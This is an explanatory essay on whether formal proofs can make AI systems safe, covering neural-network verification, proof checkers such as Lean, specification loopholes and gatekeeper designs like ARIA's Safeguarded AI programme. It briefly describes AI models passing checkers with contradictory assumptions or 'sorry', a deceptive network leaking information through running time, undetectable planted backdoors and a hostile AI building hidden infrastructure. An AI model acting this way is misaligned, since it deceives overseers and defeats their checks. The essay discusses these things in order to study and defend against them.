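Llama 3.1 405B has nearly 3,000 times as many weights as VGG16, the largest network in the competition. The competition's transformers are a better guide to language models such as Llama, which is also a transformer. They had only two or three layers because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible, and Llama is more than five million times as large. The result of 123 out of 200 slightly understates what α,β-CROWN can do, because the designers had removed the questions that were easy to prove. But transformers also contain operations that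 are harder to bound than ReLU.

Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer questions, which might be a remarkable result or a bug. A false report of a proof would be hard to catch because the designers had removed most of the questions that had counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, though even α,β-CROWN gave one.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. Yudkowsky's case for proof assumed that a simple program would check every step, but the competition doesn't yet require entrants to produce a proof that another program could check. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. Such proofs would be particularly useful for the second-placed program, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming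 tool. The organisers found none of Vibecheck's answers to be wrong.

Many verification methods also reason about exact numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds them, so a proof about the formula may not quite hold for the running program. The organisers used a single version of the software to check counterexamples, because different versions could give different results for an input very close to the boundary.

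### A guarantee from random samples

Developers can get a guarantee for much larger networks if they accept a small chance that it is false. They can do this with *randomized smoothing*, which turns an image classifier into a new one. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each copy, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most common label.

If someone alters the original picture slightly, the cloud of possible noisy copies moves slightly, but it still overlaps heavily with the old cloud. The share of copies that receive each label therefore can't change very much. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out exactly how large an alteration the vote is sure to survive:

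radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the share of all possible noisy copies that receive the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, it converts 97.7% to 2. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value.

Nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy, so p has to be estimated. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels all 10,000 copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 99.93%. A share of 99.93% corresponds to 3.2 standard deviations, which gives a radius of 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, someone could change 100 pixel values by almost 0.16 each and the winner would still be "cat".

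The theorem is exact, but the guarantee is statistical because one of the numbers in the theorem comes from a sample. There is up to a one-in-a-thousand chance that an unlucky sample makes the radius too large. The guarantee also applies to the vote, not the original network, and developers have to repeat the sampling for every picture. NNV, one of the programs in the competition, also has a sampling method. It copes better with large networks, but NNV's developers acknowledge that it provides only probabilistic guarantees.

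### Nobody has a formula for deception

Better programs and faster computers may keep raising the size limit, but people would still have to supply a specification. For images, the usual specification is that slight changes to the pixels must not change the label, which a network would satisfy even if it labeled every picture "cat".

No one has a formula that defines "does not deceive" in terms of a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a user asks a model whether a bridge is safe, and the model answers "yes". Whether the answer is true depends on the bridge, which is in neither the input nor the output. If the answer is false, it could be a lie or a mistake, depending on what the model had represented about the bridge. A specification could also refer to the model's activations, but then someone would have to know which activations represent what the model takes to be true.

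People get specifications wrong even when a network has only five numbers as inputs. Katz and colleagues specified that "clear of conflict" should never receive the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. 35 of the 36 networks they checked violated this requirement. They then decided the violations were acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating the previous advice, which might have been to turn.

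The competition's benchmark for sentence classifiers comes closest to a specification for a language system. Its designers had in mind European rules that require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. One network has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and another deals with medical queries. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the versions. The network has to assign the right class to every point in the box.

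α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs apply to a network with 128 hidden units and not to the language model that produced the numbers. A rewording that the designers didn't think of may lie outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may be a list of numbers that no real sentence produces. Even for a question as narrow as "are you a robot?", the formula only approximates what people mean.

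### Shorter proofs through understanding

People can prove things about a network without understanding it, but understanding it can make the proof much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) showed this for one-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list.

Suppose such a model takes a list of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. One way to prove its accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact answer and requires no understanding of how the model works, but each extra number multiplies the number of runs by 64.

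Now suppose researchers discover that the model gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. They can check these two steps separately. For each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, they check that the model gives more attention to the larger one. For each of the 64 numbers, they check that copying it raises the score of the right answer most. These roughly 2,100 checks cover much of what would otherwise take 16.8 million. The proof also has to allow for the most harm that the model's slight attention to smaller numbers could do.

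*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method in general terms. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation of them, and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A wrong explanation gives a weak bound, but the bound is still true, so people can use it to grade the explanation.

Gross and colleagues found that their proofs became more efficient as they used more of their understanding of the model, though they call the evidence preliminary. The main obstacle they name is "compounding structureless errors". Every network contains some leftover activity in which nobody has found a pattern. A proof has to assume the worst case for each piece of it, even if those cases could never happen together, just as separate bounds made it seem that the two-unit network could output 2. Over many layers, these worst-case errors could add up until the bound was useless. The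 models in the study had one layer and none of the ordinary hidden units that make up much of a language model.

### Arguments weaker than proof

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might avoid the obstacle by asking what typically happens instead of what happens in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which made the tiny AlgZoo networks, has pursued this idea for several years. ARC has described itself as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

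ARC looks for *heuristic arguments*, which estimate how a network behaves by treating its parts as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a model does something disastrous only when three units are all strongly active, and each is on one input in a thousand. If the units are unrelated, the disaster happens once in a billion inputs, and a million random tests would almost certainly miss it. A heuristic argument based on the weights could still estimate the rate. But if all three units respond to the same thing, the true rate could be one in a thousand. Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic argument may need correcting when someone notices such a connection.

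According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, such an argument could be as large as the network, since an algorithm rather than a person would read it. ARC's standard for success is the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that an algorithm can use a network's structure to estimate anything people can estimate by running the network on random inputs, and do so at least as well.

The results so far are modest. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes research in which methods that use a model's internals estimated the chance of rare outputs better than plain random testing. A method that searches for inputs likely to cause the rare output did better still. The team then turned to theory about simpler, untrained networks with random weights. For trained networks, the current test is AlgZoo, which ARC has not yet passed for the model with 432 weights.

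ARC's eventual aim is far more ambitious. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This would not require certainty, but it would still require a specification, in the form of a mathematically defined function that scores the model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, by how good they are. The function is allowed to be slow and impractical, which makes it easier to write than a working test, but nobody has one for "catastrophe" yet. An optional further tool would check whether outputs look good "for the right reasons", which might catch a model that had learned to fool whoever was scoring it.

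Language models also depend on a huge number of facts about the world. One example, from the discussion of David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". This fact can't be derived from the mathematics of the network, so any argument about the network would have to assume it. One participant in the discussion hopes that a training process could add such facts to the argument, in the same way that gradient descent added them to the model. That is possible, but the argument would then be another product of training that people could not easily inspect.

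In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the research "an ambitious bet" and is excited about its chances. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that at most the equivalent of ten full-time researchers are working on it.

### What theory rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as a reason why nobody could ever prove an AI safe. According to the theorem, no method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no method can always tell whether a program will eventually print "hello". If you add an instruction to print "hello" at the end of any program that prints nothing, the new program prints it only if the original one finishes. A method that could always tell whether a program prints "hello" could therefore always tell whether a program finishes,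 and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

The theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one program designed to make the proof easy, like the chips in Yudkowsky's argument. A single pass through a trained network always finishes after a fixed number of steps, and on a real computer it has a finite number of possible inputs. The main difficulty there is the enormous number of inputs to check, not the theorem.

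Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, without making it readable. In *certified training*, they add the results of bound propagation to the loss, so that gradient descent leads to weights with tight bounds. This makes the network less capable. One of the competition's benchmarks uses such networks to classify small photographs into ten categories. Ordinary networks are right more than 95% of the time on this task. When each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, the smaller certified network was right on 84% of the photographs and provably right on 66%, whatever the change. When the values could change by up to 8 steps, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Even with 1,000 seconds for each question, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 questions about six such networks.

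A designer can also plant behaviours in a network that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection of its weights can find.

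## Can an AI's outputs be proved correct when the AI cannot be?

People can check some kinds of work without knowing anything about who or what did it. Marin Mersenne, a 17th-century scholar, believed that the 21-digit number 2^67 - 1 was prime, meaning that no two smaller whole numbers multiply to make it. As Gwern recounts in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, the mathematician Frank Cole proved him wrong in 1903 by finding two factors:

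2^67 - 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Finding these numbers was hard, but anyone can multiply them with pencil and paper in a few minutes. The result doesn't depend on how Cole found them or whether he was trustworthy.

Formal proofs are similar. A simple program can check each step, but finding the proof may take an enormous number of failed attempts. Computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that for many problems no search method is nearly as fast as checking an answer.

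A small checker that people understand could therefore verify a proof that a large neural network's output is correct, even if nobody understands the network's weights.

### Proof-carrying code

This idea is older than language models. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee wanted an operating system to be able to run a stranger's program safely at full speed. Their method, which Necula set out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), has four steps:

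1. The receiver publishes a *safety policy*, a formal statement of what a program may do and what it can rely on when it starts.
2. The producer writes a program and a proof that the program obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The receiver's software works out from the program what would have to be true for it to be safe, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that.
4. If the check succeeds, the receiver runs the program as often as it likes, without further checks.

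Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give an example in which the operating system keeps a table with one entry for each user. An entry consists of a tag and some data. A user's program may read its own entry, but it may change the data only if the tag is not 0. This program obeys the policy:

```
read the tag
if the tag is 0, stop
write 7 to the data
```

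In step 3, the receiver's software derives the condition "reading the tag is allowed, and if the tag is not 0, writing the data is allowed." The policy grants both, so the proof is short.

Suppose someone deletes the second line before the program arrives. The condition becomes "reading the tag is allowed, and writing the data is allowed", whatever the tag is. The old proof doesn't establish this, and no valid proof could, so the operating system refuses the program. An altered program that still passed the check would be safe too, so the receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the program or who handled it on the way.

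Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones in a common system that checked every memory access as it happened. The receiver still had to trust the safety policy and the checker, but the core of the checker fit in a couple of pages of code.

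Producing the proofs was the hard part. Software generated them automatically for the packet filters, but Necula thought this approach was unlikely to work for programs of realistic size. He was more hopeful about compilers that would generate a proof as they translated a program.

The policy was also narrow. It protected the operating system's memory, so a filter that threw away every message would have passed. That was enough to keep the operating system safe, but a user who wanted to receive messages would have needed a different specification.

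### Lean and the 722 manuscripts

Lean, a *proof assistant*, applies the same division of labour to mathematics. It is a programming language in which people or AI systems write theorems and proofs for a computer to check. They can use any tool to find a proof, including a neural network, but Lean's *kernel*, a small program, checks every step of the finished proof. A faulty search tool can waste time, but it can't get a false theorem past a correct kernel. Dafny's users usually have to trust more software, because they rely on the large automatic solver that looks for the proof, without a separate check of its result.

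A producer could still try to cheat by changing the theorem, adding a convenient axiom, or writing "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean temporarily accept an unfinished proof. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) block all three in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. They fix the theorem's text before the AI starts, and a separate program rejects any proof that contains "sorry" or an unapproved axiom. Users must still trust the theorem's wording, the approved axioms and the kernel.

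On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, the largest display of AI-written mathematics so far. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs and warned that some results without a Lean version could contain issues.

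The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). By then, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, but a mathematician has to notice the mistake if the proof has no Lean version.

Human referees miss many such mistakes. Gwern repeats a remark by Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, that most new results in the papers it covered were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. Gwern's evidence is mostly anecdotal, but it suggests that human review alone would struggle with hundreds of manuscripts arriving on one day.

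A Lean proof doesn't show that a result is new or important. After OpenAI published ten earlier results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the October release did not endorse the proofs. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group's members still see a need for human understanding and collective checking.

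Someone also has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one in the manuscript. Mistakes here are easy to overlook. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 2 - 3 is 0. The statement "a - b + b = a" is then false, because for a = 2 and b = 3 the left side is 3. A translation can also make a theorem too easy to prove. If its conditions contradict each other, the theorem is true simply because nothing satisfies them, which makes it worthless.

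### Programs written with their proofs

Language models can also write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on thousands of tasks in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verification tool for Rust. The tasks differed between languages, so the results are hard to compare across them. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with matching specifications for 77 classical algorithms in all three languages.

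| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, solved by at least one of nine models (2025) | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| 77 algorithms, GPT-5.3 Codex (2026) | 43% | 12% | 12% |
| 77 algorithms, Gemini 3 Flash (2026) | 40% | 25% | 8% |

Dafny's solver fills in many of the steps that a model has to write out in Lean, which probably explains much of the difference. The figures for the 77 algorithms count a solution only if a second AI agreed that it used the requested algorithm. The verifier accepted 23% of GPT-5.3 Codex's Lean solutions, but only about half of those passed this second check.

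These figures are already out of date for Lean. *P³* (2026) reports that planning the program and the proof together raised Gemini 3 Pro's success on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, from 61% to 72%. Ganguly and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Fable 5, in a system that can divide one proof among hundreds of copies. Some copies prove lemmas for others to use. Yudkowsky hoped in 2005 that an AI would do something similar for its own rewrites. The system settled all 189 VERINA tasks by proving or disproving each statement.

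That result measures only proving, because the programs already existed. The team also built a harder test from Rust programs translated into Lean. Numbers in these programs have a fixed size, so a proof that a sum is correct must also show that the sum never grows too large to store. The system proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements about these programs, with 30 minutes for each.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

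Suppose someone asks for a routine that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the result must be in order. This is a complete answer in Lean:

```
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem states that no item in the result is larger than a later one. The last line is the proof, and it is correct because an empty list has no items to be out of order.

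The obvious repairs leave other loopholes. For the input 3, 1, 2, 1, each specification below allows the output beside it.

| What the specification requires | An output it allows |
|---|---|
| The result is in order | an empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Every item in it also comes from the input | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Every item in the input also appears in it | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
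| It is in order and contains each value exactly as often as the input does | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

The last specification allows only the correct output for each input, but it doesn't cover speed. A routine could satisfy it by trying every possible arrangement until it found one in order, which could take more than 2 × 10^18 attempts for 20 different numbers.

Specifications for tasks less familiar than sorting often have similar gaps. CLEVER is a set of 161 Lean tasks in which the AI writes the specification as well as the program and proof. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of them, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Another 13 tasks had descriptions with more than one reasonable reading. The best AI system succeeded on 96.2% of the tasks with sound specifications, so it failed less often than CLEVER's creators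 did when they wrote the specifications.

Other collections also have faults, though fewer. Zhao and colleagues cite a report of errors in 10% of VERINA's specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications poorly translated from another language.

Real software is harder still. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real problems in open-source programs, most of them bug reports. In one report, a chart was partly cut off because the software had miscalculated its edges. The specification requires the box around the chart to contain every point and to touch a point on each side. Without the second requirement, a box that was far too large would pass.

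The team tested Claude Opus 4.8 on these problems. About a quarter of its fixes that passed all the ordinary tests still failed on some other input. When the team gave it a correct formal specification, it solved 95% of the problems, up from 85% without one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. The ones that failed usually had the same flaw as the first sorting specification, which was that they covered only part of the required behaviour.

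These results suggest that a proof is most useful when someone other than the program's author has got the specification right. Ma and colleagues accept that nothing can formally guarantee that a specification matches what people want.

### What the checker can miss

The program in the proof may also differ from the program that runs. The software in *SWE-Proof* is in Python, but the proofs are about versions in other languages and assume, without proof, how existing functions behave. *SWE-Proof* compares the versions on at least 100,000 generated inputs for each problem. Ganguly and colleagues likewise ran their Rust programs and the Lean translations on the same inputs. This is good practice, but the guarantee for the real software then rests partly on testing.

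Models can also pass the checker without proving what was asked. Zhao and colleagues found that some inserted a contradictory assumption, from which any conclusion follows. Bursuc and colleagues had to scan for such tricks before accepting a solution. The tricks use features that verification languages include for people with unfinished proofs, so a strict acceptance check can stop them.

An error in the kernel would be more serious, because a false proof could then look exactly like a true one. The developers of Rocq, an older proof assistant, publish a list of past kernel bugs, some of which allowed people to prove a contradiction. A kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely, and others can independently write a second checker and run the same proof through both, but nobody can do anything comparable for the network that wrote the proof.

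### Where the method stops

The method works best when people can state in full what a correct output is. A theorem's statement already specifies what a proof must establish. A compiler is correct if every program it produces behaves as the source code requires. For a protocol that keeps copies of a database consistent, the specification might be that no two computers ever record different values for the same entry.

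Most tasks people give language models have no such specification. Whether a patient should have an operation, for example, depends partly on what the patient cares about. A persuasive essay can mislead because of what the writer left out, even if a checker could confirm every sentence. Nobody has reliable axioms for the people and markets that an AI running a business would act on.

A partial specification can still be useful in such cases. Developers could prove that the software handling an AI's payments never lets it spend more than $100 a day. The AI might spend the $100 foolishly, but the developers would have limited the damage.

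A correct proof is also not evidence of good intentions. A network that was trying to deceive its developers could write a flawless sorting routine, perhaps to earn their trust. The complete sorting specification determines what the routine returns, but the network could still write the routine to vary its running time to pass information to another program. If the developers care about running time, they have to include it in the specification too.

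## Can proofs about the AI's surroundings keep it safe?

Yudkowsky thought proof could work for events inside a processor, but nobody had reliable axioms for hospitals, weather or politics. Two later proposals try to extend proof to events outside the processor. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want machines that cannot act without a proof that the action follows the rules. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues want a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings, so that people can prove what its actions will and will not do there.

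### Hardware that runs only proved code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) start from proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a published policy. They propose building the check into powerful computer chips, so that a chip would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet its rules. They propose the same for drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories, and call the rules built into such a machine a *provable contract*.

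In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, terrorists use an AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA and spread the virus with drones. Provable contracts could stop them at several points. The design software would not release a design without a proof that the virus was safe for humans, the synthesiser would not make the DNA, and the drones would not take off. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, and then the chips that run advanced AI.

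They expect that the most powerful programs on those chips will generally not be neural networks, whose workings look "far too messy" to verify. They think networks succeed because gradient descent can improve them in small steps, while searching through all possible programs is hopeless. Once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, ordinary code could run it just as fast. So they would train a network, extract what it has learned, and rewrite that as code with a proof. Either the AI would write the code itself, or interpretability tools would recover the algorithm from its weights.

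This is the weakest part of the plan. ARC still cannot explain a network with 432 weights to its own standard, and nobody has turned a language model into readable code. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI might need general intelligence to write out all its knowledge as code, in which case the dangerous version would exist before the safe one.

Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless call their approach the only path to controllable general AI. They argue that because a computer has a finite number of states, if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This is right in principle, since checking every state would either prove the property or find a violation. But the proof might be too long for anyone to find, so a system can be safe even if nobody can prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, but reply that people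 would then be relying on evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate.

The argument also covers only the computer's states. Whether a piece of DNA is safe for humans depends on human bodies, so the proof would need a mathematical model of those too.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make that model an explicit part of the system. Their approach has three components:

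- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what people are unsure about.
- The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a guarantee, which people can audit, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

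The AI can remain opaque because the verifier can check its proposed actions before they happen. This resembles MIRI's 2013 idea of proving things only about a top control layer.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Grade 0 | A middle grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
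| Safety specification | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to state | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 4: software that keeps trying new inputs to make the AI fail | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They think strong guarantees require a verifier of at least grade 8, which lets people calculate how much of the AI's possible behaviour the checks have not yet covered. A grade 9 verifier gives an upper limit that the true probability of failure never exceeds. Running a standard set of tests on a model, as developers do now, is grade 2.

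A world model gets only a grade of 1 if it is a simulator built from an unreadable neural network. It gets a 4 if someone has formally verified that it is a correct simplification of the laws of physics. One system can use models of different grades, such as a rigorous model of its own sensors and a much looser model of the people around it.

### The jammed drain

A water tank shows how the components fit together. The tank holds at most 10 units and now contains 9. An AI decides how much water to add at each step, and between 1 and 2 units drain away in the same time. The world model is

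new level = old level + amount added - amount drained

and the specification is that the level must never exceed 10. A program called a gatekeeper has to approve each action. If the AI proposes to add 2 units, the gatekeeper considers the worst case, in which only 1 unit drains away. The new level is then 9 + 2 - 1 = 10, so it can prove that the action is safe. It refuses a proposal to add 3, because the level could reach 11. It doesn't need to know why the AI wanted to add any water.

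Suppose the drain jams shut just after the gatekeeper approves the 2 units. The level reaches 11, and the tank overflows. The proof was valid, but the world model was wrong about the drain.

The designers could allow for a jam by letting the amount drained be anything from 0 to 2. The gatekeeper would then approve at most 1 unit, so the tank wouldn't overflow if the drain jammed. Other things could also go wrong. The gauge might read 9 when the tank contains 10. The model also tracks the water level only at the end of each step, so if the pump delivers 2 units before any water drains, the tank overflows during a step that the gatekeeper has proved safe. Adding possibilities to the model makes the guarantee more reliable but also makes the gatekeeper more restrictive. If the model allowed for every conceivable fault, the gatekeeper might never approve any water.

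Dalrymple and colleagues suggest putting a number on the model's own reliability. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, an AI that is provably safe in the model will stay safe in the real world for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 - ε)ⁿ

Suppose the drain has a one in 1,000 chance of jamming at each step. Over 1,000 steps, or just under 17 hours at one step a minute, the guarantee falls to 37%. The actual odds would probably be better, since a jam matters only when the tank is nearly full. If the chance of jamming were one in a million, the guarantee would be 99.9%.

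Yudkowsky had used the same arithmetic to argue for proof, because proofs from one set of axioms share a single source of failure. A physical device can fail at any step, so the risk adds up again. Someone also has to estimate ε from the records of real drains, because a proof can't supply its value.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's reply

In 2024 Andrew Dickson objected that proofs of this kind cannot guarantee how a physical system will behave. A proof applies to a mathematical description, and the real system may differ from it, as the tank did. He argued that there is no adequate description for the dangers that worry people most, because biology and society have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. The proof would also still depend on someone inspecting the machine in the laboratory to confirm that it is the one in the proof and that nobody has altered it.

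Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He acknowledged that the change to provably safe technology might bring great hardship and loss of life. But he said, as Yudkowsky had, that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable. He also argued that physicists have a complete account of everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in it. Researchers were starting to translate some of these models into Lean. He expected that by 2026 AI systems would be able to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD, which would make verified designs quick and cheap to produce.

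His forecast about theorem proving has held up fairly well. But better provers don't resolve Dickson's question about where the models would come from. No matter how powerful it is, a prover given the first model of the tank will prove that adding 2 units is safe.

The laws of physics help less than they seem to. Critics in the discussion pointed out that nobody has worked out how water freezes from the fundamental laws alone, without using experiments to choose the approximations. One of Omohundro's defenders answered that an impossibly powerful computer could do it. Both may be right, but a gatekeeper has to run on a real computer, and it would also need the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

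New physics is probably a smaller problem than failures like the jammed drain, which happened under known physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

Another critic showed that the difficulty arises even in software. A programmer could prove that a robot's software never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But it would be hard to prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database somewhere on the internet. Each message the program sends may be harmless by itself, so the specification would have to describe every way in which a sequence of messages could do damage. If this is hard for software, which is perfectly precise, proving that a piece of DNA cannot harm people indirectly would be much harder.

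Tegmark and Omohundro partly address the inspection problem by proposing machines with sensors that detect tampering and then erase the cryptographic keys the machines need to work. Inspectors could then visit less often, although they would still have to trust the factory that fitted the sensors. An attacker could also set off the sensors to disable a machine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have defeated some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

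A critic asked Omohundro whether he hoped to prove that an AI with a mind like a human brain would always act safely. Omohundro said he had the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, using software that has no security holes and hardware that leaks no secrets. The critic replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge, and said that the final state he had in mind would require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure. Reaching that state would depend on politics at least as much as on mathematics.

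### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues answer a more general version of Dickson's objection. They first say that a world model can include its own uncertainty, for instance by listing everything a person might do and requiring the AI to be safe in each case. This works for the tank, where the gatekeeper can lower the AI's limit by 1 if a worker might add up to 1 unit by hand. But a person might do almost anything with a chatbot's advice, so a gatekeeper that had to allow for every case would have to refuse nearly every answer.

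They also argue that an AI could threaten humanity only by reliably carrying out complicated plans, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because a gatekeeper needs a model that covers every plan the AI might try, and the AI needs one good enough for only a single plan. The AI's model might also be encoded in its weights in a form nobody could audit.

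Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down. An engineer who reads "between 1 and 2 units drain away" can ask what happens if the drain jams. If the AI had only passed a thousand tests, perhaps nobody would have thought about the drain. But people may remember that something was "proved" and forget the assumptions behind the proof.

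The approach is therefore most promising where people already have good models and can check them. Engineers write such models by hand for aircraft controllers, and programmers have formally verified a small operating system kernel called seL4, though this took enormous effort. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose software that monitors whether the model's assumptions still hold and switches to a simpler backup system when they fail. This would help with faults that develop slowly, but in the tank example it would detect the jam one step too late.

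### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. In November 2023 it opened an area called Mathematics for Safe AI. In the area's founding document, Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. One of the beliefs set out in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* is that people will eventually build auditable models covering both the physical and the social conditions for human flourishing. Dickson later disputed this belief.

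The agency then committed £59 million over four years to a programme in this area, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). The plan, which Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out as its first director, was to use advanced AI to help build gatekeepers for other AI systems. It had three parts:

1. Researchers would create a language for world models and specifications, and software to check proofs.
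2. A single organisation would use machine learning to train AI systems that a gatekeeper could verify.
3. Other teams would apply the results to something valuable, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

Dalrymple wanted to finish with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He hoped this would persuade the countries and companies competing over AI that they could agree to use powerful systems only inside such safeguards. He estimated they would need to believe that the work would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

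ARIA had set aside £18 million for the second part but cancelled the award shortly before applications were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had improved faster than he expected, so ordinary models would probably soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop. Paying a dedicated team to develop them therefore seemed much less valuable, and he thought ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. He became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the beginning, took over as director.

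In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out a new plan that moved the £18 million to the language and software. The plan states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency has cancelled its planned second call for projects on physical systems, but the projects it had already funded will run to completion.

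In August 2026 ARIA reorganised all its research. The Sociable quotes ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, as saying that 14 areas were being consolidated into seven. Mathematics for Safe AI became part of *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, which covers trust between people and machines more broadly. A notice with Dalrymple's original document says the old area's remit "continues in full" and the change affected no active funding. ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* likewise says every live programme continues as planned. The programme's main cuts came before the reorganisation and for other reasons.

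| Part of the original plan | What ARIA did |
|---|---|
| Language for world models, and proof-checking software | Kept it and gave it more money |
| £18 million to train AI systems that a gatekeeper could verify | Cancelled it in November 2025 |
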